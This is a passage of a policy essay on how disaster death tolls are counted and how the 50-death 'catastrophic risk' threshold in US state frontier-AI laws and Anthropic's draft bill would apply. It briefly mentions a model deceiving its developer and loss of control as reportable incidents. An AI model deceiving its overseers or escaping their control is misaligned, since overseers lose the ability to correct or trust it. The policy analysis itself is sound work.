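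The official death toll from the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979, was always small. A federal task group estimated a collective dose of 33 person-sieverts among the 2.16 million people living within 50 miles, and projected less than one fatal cancer, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Population dose and health impact of the accident*. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island gave 0.7 deaths as an example of such a projection and explained that this was an average, with about a 50% chance of no deaths, a 35% chance of one and a 12% chance of two. Under all of its estimates, the commission thought it practically certain that fewer than ten people would die.

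Later risk coefficients hardly change the result. At 5% per sievert:

33 person-sieverts × 0.05 = 1.65 deaths

Even the top of the task group's dose range, 53 person-sieverts, gives about five deaths at a risk of 10% per sievert. Projecting 50 deaths at the usual 5% would require 1,000 person-sieverts, about 30 times the estimated dose. The response was also much less disruptive than at Fukushima. According to *A comparative assessment of major international disasters*, more than half of the 663,500 people in the area stayed, and 98% of those who left were back within three weeks.

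Wing, Richardson and colleagues concluded in *A Re-Analysis of Cancer Incidence Near the Three Mile Island Nuclear Plant* that some people must have received far more radiation than officials estimated. Residents had reported vomiting and hair loss, which are symptoms of very high exposure. In the areas with the heaviest modeled exposure, 112 people developed cancer between 1981 and 1985, compared with about 75 expected.

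But the areas with no estimated exposure had only 62 cases, compared with about 93 expected. The analysis compares neighbourhoods within ten miles of the plant, so it provides evidence of where cancers were concentrated but no death toll. In *Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident Data Revisited* (1997), a news release from NIEHS, the US environmental health institute, Wing acknowledged that the study did not by itself prove high exposures.

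Whether a first count rises or falls depends largely on the kind of list it starts from. New York's count began with people nobody could reach, and it fell as they turned up or officials found errors. The counts in Flint and Puerto Rico began with deaths that had already met a strict test, so later researchers were likely to find more. So it is risky to assume that a first official count must be too low.

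Neither these three cases nor the other seven are a random sample, so they can't show how often first counts are too low. To find that out, someone would have to compare the early and later tolls of every disaster above a certain size. Even that would miss disasters whose first count nobody re-examined.

### Who gains from a high or a low toll

Official bodies produced all seven lowest figures in the table and only two of the highest. This fits the suspicion that governments and companies understate death tolls. The Indian government, which would have had to cover any shortfall in the Bhopal fund, did not use the state government's higher toll in court. Puerto Rico's government stopped sharing its mortality data while its official toll was 64. The United Nations agencies publicized the smaller of their two totals for Chernobyl.

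Official counts can also be low for an innocent reason. Officials issue death certificates and pay compensation, so they usually need names, and lists of names tend to be short. This explanation is easiest to tell apart from self-interest when a source's figure goes against its interests.

Several counts were higher than the interests or views of the people behind them would suggest. Japanese authorities have to pay condolence money for each disaster-related death, but their panels have certified 2,350 in Fukushima. Puerto Rico's governor commissioned the study that produced a toll 46 times the official one. The government's own radiation advisers raised their estimate for Windscale from 20 deaths to about 100 while ministers were playing down the danger. Garwin, who supported nuclear power, used an older dose estimate and projected 34,200 deaths from Chernobyl, more than the 27,000 that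 Gronlund projected for an advocacy group.

The clearest evidence of an interested party limiting a calculation comes from Three Mile Island. In December 1986 a federal court set the terms for the dose estimates in the original cancer study. According to Wing and colleagues, the order prohibited worst-case estimates unless they implied less than 0.01 health effects. It also required an analyst chosen by the nuclear insurers' lawyers to approve the nature and scope of the work. Researchers working under those terms could hardly have reported high doses. But the order cannot explain the low projections made seven years earlier, in 1979.

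The other side had money at stake too. More than 2,000 residents had filed damage claims, and part of Wing's work was among their evidence. Judge Sylvia Rambo, who had issued the 1986 order, rejected that evidence and dismissed the claims in 1996, according to NIEHS.

Fraud by claimants explains little of the largest fall in any of these tolls. By September 2003 New York police had made about 40 arrests over false claims of lost relatives, CBS News reported, while the city had removed nearly 4,000 names from its list. Some frauds surely went undetected, and police elsewhere also made arrests, but honest mistakes and confusion probably account for most of the removed names.

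An organization's interests seem to affect which figure it publicizes, and whether it releases its data, more than they affect its calculations. The United Nations agencies could reach a low total for Chernobyl by choosing which groups to include, without inventing a number.

People also defend figures they gain nothing from. After September 11, American officials kept citing 5,000 or 6,000 deaths for weeks after lower counts were public, though Lipton thought the error was probably unintentional. New York's mayor called reporters' interest in the falling count "macabre". Lori Barzvi, whose brother died in the attack, told Lipton she had watched the number fall and worried that a smaller toll would make the attack easier to forget.

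## How a threshold of 50 or 100 deaths would treat such disasters

None of the seven disasters involved an AI model, and no court has yet ruled on the definition of catastrophic risk in the California, New York and Illinois laws, so applying that definition to these disasters is hypothetical. The exercise is still useful because the disasters raise questions about different parts of the definition. At Chernobyl, the number of serious injuries would be enough to decide within days whether the threshold was met. At Fukushima, the difficulty would be proving causation, and in Flint it would be deciding whether the harm came from a "single incident".

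### When somebody would have to count

Most duties in the three laws look ahead. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model, and it can do both before anyone is hurt. An actual toll matters when a developer has to decide whether to report a "critical safety incident". One kind of critical safety incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and only this kind can require a count of victims. (A model's deception of its developer also depends on the number 50, because it must show "materially increased catastrophic risk", but nobody needs to have been harmed.)

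In California and Illinois, loss of control of a model is reportable if it causes a single death or bodily injury. The same is true if someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. So if an escaped model caused a disaster, the developer would have to report it as soon as it knew of one injured person. Once people have been hurt, the number 50 mainly affects cases in which the model did what its user wanted, for instance by giving expert help with a chemical weapon or attacking a power grid unsupervised. (A regulator might call the second case a loss of control too, since neither law defines the term.)

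In California, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough for "a reasonable belief" that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows 72 hours from a reasonable belief. In all three states, the limit is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

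All these periods depend on what the developer knows, so a developer would not miss a deadline just because the 51st victim died years after the event. But the standard of knowledge then matters. In Flint, the main statistical estimate implied about an 84% chance of more than 50 excess deaths. A developer who read such an estimate would struggle to deny having a reasonable belief. In California, it could at least argue that it had discovered only an estimate.

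The Act is most naturally read to require that more than 50 people actually died or were seriously injured, but a smaller harm may be enough if the risk behind it was large. Suppose an attacker released a nerve agent in a full stadium, but the device failed and only three people died. A judge could reasonably treat the incident as reportable, because the California legislature told courts to construe the Act liberally. Someone would then have to estimate how many people might have died instead of counting those who did.

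The laws don't assign anyone independent to check a developer's count. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require annual outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Those audits cover the section of the act on risk frameworks and transparency reports, not the separate section on incident reporting. Members of the public can report incidents in all three states, so epidemiologists who found dozens of uncounted deaths could go to the regulator themselves. Officials must review developers' reports, but reviewing reports from the public is optional.

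A developer that wrongly decides it has nothing to report faces a modest penalty. In California the maximum is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the California and Illinois acts set no civil penalty for them. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. New York's original law would have allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

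These penalties are for failing to report, and the number of deaths affects them only indirectly. In California and Illinois, the amount depends on "the severity of the violation", and an attorney general could argue that concealing 4,000 deaths is more severe than concealing 51. Under the federal FRONTIER Act bill, each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a developer that reported 30 days late could in theory be fined $30 million. That would give developers a much stronger reason to contest a count.

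### Applying the definition to the seven disasters

Suppose that in each case a model gave expert help with a weapon or carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, and that the disaster would not have happened without the model. A court would still have to decide how many people died or were seriously injured, whether the model materially contributed to that harm, and whether all of it arose from a single incident. The table assumes that the threshold is met only if more than 50 people were actually harmed.

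| Disaster | Dead and seriously injured | More than 50? | More than 100? | Main question for a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London smog | About 4,000 excess deaths | Yes | Yes | None |
| Bhopal | 5,479 certified deaths | Yes | Yes | None |
| Chernobyl | 136 identified people | Yes | Yes | None |
| Puerto Rico | 64 confirmed deaths, about 3,000 excess deaths | Yes | Only with excess deaths | Was it a single incident? |
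| Flint | 90 patients, including 12 who died | Yes | Only with excess deaths | Was it a single incident? |
| Fukushima | 2,350 certified deaths | Only with evacuation deaths | Only with evacuation deaths | Did the model materially contribute? |
| Windscale | Nobody identified, about 190 projected cancers | Only with projected victims | Only with projected victims | Do projected victims count? |

With the seriously injured counted alongside the dead, Chernobyl would have passed both 50 and 100 almost at once. The accident gave 134 people radiation sickness, and two workers died of other injuries, for a total of 136 dead or seriously injured. Doctors had confirmed 104 of the 134 cases within several days. The dispute over whether Chernobyl will eventually kill 4,000 people or 60,000 would not affect whether the developer had to report it.

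Counting injuries adds its own uncertainty. In AGORA's copy, the California Act uses "bodily injury" for loss of control, "serious physical injury" for the 24-hour deadline and "serious injury" for catastrophic risk, and defines none of them. Lawyers often assume that a legislature means different things by different phrases. Because the definition of catastrophic risk omits the word "physical", a lawyer might argue that severe mental illness counts. If a court agreed, a disaster that forced many people from their homes could pass the threshold of 50 without any deaths.

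#### Flint and Puerto Rico: a single incident

Flint had 90 recorded cases of Legionnaires' disease. A pneumonia that kills about one patient in ten is serious by any ordinary standard, though a defence lawyer might argue that a disease is not an "injury". If each case counts, Flint passes a threshold of 50 but not 100. If a court also accepted the estimate of about 70 excess pneumonia deaths, which should already include most of the 12 official ones, the total would be:

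78 surviving patients + 70 excess deaths = 148

At least 20 of the 78 died after the state's 30-day limit. If 20 of them are also among the 70 excess deaths, the total falls to 128, which is still above 100.

This choice could decide a lawsuit under the stalled Illinois bill that would protect developers from liability for harm to 100 or more people. A developer that had met the bill's other conditions could be protected if 128 victims were counted, but not if 90 were.

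A court would also have to decide whether Flint was one incident. The city changed its water supply only once, but people fell ill over 17 months, and the state blamed a hospital where 51 of the 90 patients had been. If the hospital outbreak was a separate incident, its 51 cases would just meet a threshold of "more than 50", and the other 39 cases would fall short. A developer could then bring the count down to 50 by showing that one of the 51 had caught the disease elsewhere.

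A more natural view is that one change to the water supply caused both groups of cases, because the river also supplied the hospital. But adopting that view requires scientists to agree on where the bacteria came from, and they could not.

A cyberattack using an AI model could in principle cause a power cut like the one after Hurricane Maria, when the average household in Puerto Rico went 84 days without electricity. The deaths from such an attack could count as coming from a single incident even if they were spread over months and thousands of homes, because the definition does not require the deaths to occur at the same time or place.

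Suppose instead that the model attacked the grid in September and the water pumps in October. Under the enacted wording, which no longer mentions a "course of conduct", a court might treat the attacks as two incidents. If each had caused half of the 64 confirmed deaths, neither would reach 50. If each had caused half of the roughly 3,000 excess deaths, both would far exceed it. The "single incident" requirement is therefore most likely to keep a disaster below the threshold when officials count only confirmed deaths.

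#### Fukushima: a material contribution

If a model had disabled the cooling systems at Fukushima, it would clearly have contributed to the meltdowns. It is less clear whether the model would have contributed materially to the death of a nursing-home resident after a long bus evacuation. Radiation did not kill her. She was on the bus because officials had ordered people to leave or staff had decided to leave without an order, and the journey was badly organized.

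The better argument is probably that these decisions did not break the link to the developer's model, though the developer could argue that they did. American courts generally hold a person who injures someone responsible for further harm from ordinary medical treatment, even careless treatment, because injured people foreseeably need treatment. An evacuation is an equally foreseeable response to a meltdown. The definition also does not require the model to be the sole or main cause.

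That argument is strongest for the first weeks. The 60 hospital patients who died within three months of the evacuation would be enough to pass 50. The argument is much weaker for someone who had a stroke in temporary housing four years later, after officials had decided to keep the town closed. But reaching the threshold doesn't depend on such cases, because Fukushima Prefecture has 381 certified deaths from the first month. Even if the earthquake and tsunami caused most of those, the evacuation could still account for more than 50.

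#### Windscale: victims nobody can identify

Counting the injured raises Windscale's projected toll but does not help identify any victims. The 1982 estimate was 20 deaths, well below 50. If a treated cancer is a serious injury, however, that estimate covers up to 267 people, including 260 with thyroid cancer and seven who would die of other causes. Windscale would therefore pass both 50 and 100 under every official projection if injuries count, but would pass neither if a court required identified victims.

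A court could reasonably insist on that when deciding whether harm had already occurred. But before the fire, a projection would have been the only evidence about the risk. The same release could therefore count as a catastrophic risk while a developer was planning for it, yet never become a reportable incident after it happened. This odd result would follow from using one number for both forecasts and past harm.

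### Does the number matter more than the method?

If only deaths counted, the states' choice of 50 instead of 100 would matter less than the choice of counting method. With the lowest serious estimate of deaths for each of the seven disasters, lowering the threshold from 100 to 50 changes the result only for Puerto Rico. With the highest estimates, it changes the result for Flint and perhaps Windscale, whose highest estimate is about 100. At a threshold of 50, switching from the lowest estimates to the highest changes the result for Windscale, Chernobyl, Fukushima and Flint.

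If a law counts the injured as well as the dead, Chernobyl passes either threshold on identified victims alone. Flint and Puerto Rico pass 50 but not 100 if only confirmed deaths and diagnosed patients count. At a threshold of 50, Windscale also passes if projected victims count, and Fukushima passes if evacuation deaths count.

Lowering the threshold from 100 to 50 makes up for a count that misses half of the deaths, but a count can miss far more. In Flint, the state confirmed about one death for every six in the statistical estimate. If officials miss deaths at that rate and nobody counts the injured, a disaster has to kill about 300 people before the official count reaches 50. In Puerto Rico, there was one confirmed death for every 46 in the main estimate. At that rate, the true toll would have to reach about 2,300.

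The choice between 50 and 100 matters more in a sudden disaster. If an AI model caused a train crash that killed 70 people, every counting method would give 70, and the developer's duty to report would depend on which threshold the legislature had chosen. The seven disasters can't show which situation will be more common with AI, because they are all slow and nearly all unusually large.

### Ways to make a count more certain

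A legislature could count only deaths that occur within a set period. California's criminal law has a similar rule. If a victim dies more than three years and a day after an attack, courts presume that the killing was not criminal, and the prosecution has to overcome that presumption. A three-year limit would keep about 2,000 of the 2,350 certified deaths from Fukushima but exclude nearly all radiation-induced cancers from Windscale. It would make the count more certain mainly by leaving out the deaths that are hardest to prove.

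A much shorter window would be simpler to apply but would exclude deaths that few people dispute. Many countries count a road death only if the victim dies within 30 days of the crash. In Flint, a 30-day window starting when the water supply changed would have ended before the first recorded case. For a long exposure, the window would have to start when each person was exposed or fell ill, and investigators often don't know the date of exposure.

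Another remedy is to name an estimation method, for example excess deaths as calculated by a state health department, and a standard of proof such as "more likely than not". That would have given a clear answer in Flint, where every version of the main estimate met that standard for 50 deaths. But the method needs death records from after the event, so it cannot help a developer with a 72-hour deadline. It also cannot detect 50 deaths among too many others. If ordinary chance is the only source of variation, an excess of 50 stands out only where the normal number of deaths is below about 650:

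1.96 × √650 ≈ 50

About 8,400 people die in the United States on an average day, and chance alone can move that number by about 180 either way. If a cyberattack on pharmacies killed 50 people across the country in one day, nobody could find those deaths in the national total. Investigators would need to look at a smaller group, such as patients who relied on a medicine the attack made unavailable.

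Of the three states, New York could add such rules most easily. According to Cooley, the state's new office in the Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the law, and can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". California's legislature gave no similar power to its agency. No one has tested whether New York's power extends to a method for counting deaths, but the office could at least ask developers to explain how they arrived at a toll.

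A third remedy is to require updates as deaths emerge. All three state laws say that a developer "may" amend a report, so a developer that reported ten deaths would not have to update its report when the toll reached 1,000. Legislators could easily change "may" to "must". The voluntary code of practice under the EU's AI Act goes further, asking developers of the most capable general-purpose models to update an initial report at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved.

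A duty to update reports would have worked for the London smog, where deaths registered in the second week greatly changed the estimated toll. But a developer that believes 30 people have been harmed may never file a first report, leaving nothing to update. The law would also have to require a first report that does not depend on a final count.

### Triggers that don't need a death toll

American nuclear law has had such a trigger since the 1960s. If an accident qualifies as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator gives up most defences based on lack of fault, which makes it easier for people nearby to claim compensation. To qualify under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, an accident must meet one test for radiation outside the site and another for damage.

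An accident passes the radiation test if someone outside the site received, or could have received, a dose above 200 millisieverts to the whole body or 300 to the thyroid, or if the ground was sufficiently contaminated. It passes the damage test if at least five people outside the site died or went to hospital within 30 days with clinical evidence of radiation injury. For the damage test, the commission can also rely on financial losses, including losses that will probably occur later.

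These rules include a counting window, a standard of diagnosis, and a measure of exposure that officials can use before cancers appear, all of which the AI laws lack. At Windscale, no measured thyroid dose reached the limit, but some unmeasured children may have received up to 360 millisieverts. Officials could have considered the radiation test within weeks of the fire, but the first official estimate of deaths took 25 years.

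In 1980 the commission applied the rules to the accident at Three Mile Island and decided that it was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Official estimates put the highest dose to anyone outside the site at less than 1 millisievert, far below the limit. Residents who sued therefore had to prove fault as well as causation. Some believed that officials had greatly underestimated the doses. An exposure trigger avoids a dispute over deaths, but people can still dispute the exposure, especially if the operator made the measurements.

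The European Union's Seveso Directive, which covers industrial sites with dangerous chemicals, relies more on the event itself. National governments must notify the European Commission of an accident if it meets any one of several criteria. One death is enough, as is one person outside the site spending at least 24 hours in hospital. Governments must also report an accident that involves at least 5% of the quantity of a listed chemical at which the strictest safety rules apply. For methyl isocyanate, the chemical that escaped at Bhopal, that quantity is 0.15 tonnes, so the trigger is:

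150 kg × 0.05 = 7.5 kg

The tank at Bhopal held about 40 tons. Officials could have established within hours that the leak was thousands of times larger than the trigger, without knowing whether 3,000 or 10,000 people had died.

Two other criteria in the directive would be useful for disasters like Fukushima and Hurricane Maria, because neither requires anyone to decide what killed an elderly evacuee or a dialysis patient. One applies if an evacuation or an order to stay indoors lasts more than two hours and totals at least 500 person-hours (200 people for two and a half hours, for example). The other applies to cuts in water, electricity, gas or telephone service that last more than two hours and total at least 1,000 person-hours. These thresholds are low enough to produce many reports. A family of three without power for 84 days accounts for more than 6,000 person-hours. Such thresholds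 are suitable for alerting a regulator, but far too low to define a catastrophe.

The EU's AI Act takes a simpler approach, under which an incident is "serious" if it directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to someone's health. Providers still have to judge what caused the harm, but for high-risk systems the reporting deadline after a death can start once the provider suspects a causal link, and the first report may be incomplete.

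The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill, also uses event-based triggers. It makes theft of a model's weights or loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt, while California and Illinois require a death or bodily injury in both cases. This removes the need to count casualties for those events, but it makes the definition of "loss of control" much more important, because a model that briefly ignored an instruction might qualify. The bill also keeps the threshold of 50 for harm from a catastrophic risk, so a weapon attack that a user carried out with a model's help could still lead to a dispute over the count.

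Legislators could avoid most such disputes by making any death or serious injury reportable if it results from the kinds of conduct already listed in the definition. Someone would still have to show that the model contributed to the harm, but not how many people were harmed. The extra reports should be manageable, because chemical attacks and unsupervised cyberattacks that injure people should be rare, and regulators would want to know if they were common.

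### The case for a bare number

A definition without a counting method has advantages for planning. A developer assessing whether a model could help someone release a deadly virus has to ask whether the release could kill a handful of people or thousands. The difference between two ways of estimating excess deaths is small compared with the uncertainty about whether the attack would work. A statute that named one method could also prevent a developer or a court from using better evidence later. If a 1982 rule had fixed the accepted estimate of radiation risk, it would have preserved a figure that scientists soon quadrupled.

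The shared number also lets a developer use one risk assessment for all three state laws, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as a de facto national standard. If each state added its own time limit for counting deaths, the same incident might count as a catastrophe in New York but not in Illinois.

In *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, the consultant Neely (2026) argues that a test a court can apply is more useful than voluntary principles, and that setting a threshold for one government power does not mean smaller harms are acceptable. Neely also warns that companies tend to propose thresholds they can meet, and expects the arguments to be about definitions, the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent". These concerns are a good reason to look beyond the number, and they also weaken the claim that a number makes the law clear.

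### Objections to Anthropic's draft

The number 50 attracted little public attention while states used it mainly for planning and reporting. It drew more in October 2026 with Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model that posed a sufficiently large and imminent risk. Truthdig's *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026) put the moral objection most bluntly in its headline. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that critics accused the draft of letting companies "dictate acceptable body counts", but explained that the threshold concerned anticipated harm.

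The phrase "free kills" is unfair if it means that a developer could harm 50 people without legal consequences. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft would not remove companies' liability or stop the government from using other tools, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026). He also said the wording came directly from California law.

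But the draft borrows California's number for a different purpose, so the objection is stronger against it than against the state laws. In California, a developer whose risk assessment finds a danger to 40 people can still take precautions, and the state loses little except some disclosure. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not obtain a blocking order based on a forecast of 40 deaths unless the property damage was large enough. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would also bar other agencies from suspending a model and would override some state laws on incident reporting.

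Most of the detailed criticism was about other parts of the draft. According to Novara Media, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called it an "absurdly high bar" that officials would have to show both an imminent threat and that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objected that outside evaluators would need no license and that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the evaluators or the Commerce Department. The judge would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

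These provisions would make disputes over projected tolls harder to resolve. For Chernobyl, qualified scientists projected 4,000 and 60,000 deaths using almost the same risk per unit of radiation, because they counted different populations. A judge facing forecasts of 20 and 300 deaths from a new model could not defer to a regulator and would have to choose between the experts. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model. Officials would therefore struggle to settle in advance how to project deaths.

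The word "imminent" causes a further problem for slow disasters. A release of radioactive or toxic material might be hours away, but most of the deaths decades away. A sensible judge would ask whether the release was imminent, but a developer could argue that the deaths must be imminent too. A bill could prevent that argument by stating that only the incident must be imminent and that later deaths still count.

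*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cimino as saying that the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz replied that the company's willingness to circulate such terms was itself a bad sign. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, and Cimino acknowledged that it may be "time to re-evaluate thresholds". Lowering the threshold to ten deaths would let the government act against smaller dangers, but a judge would still need to know whether to count a death five years later, or one that exists only in a projection.
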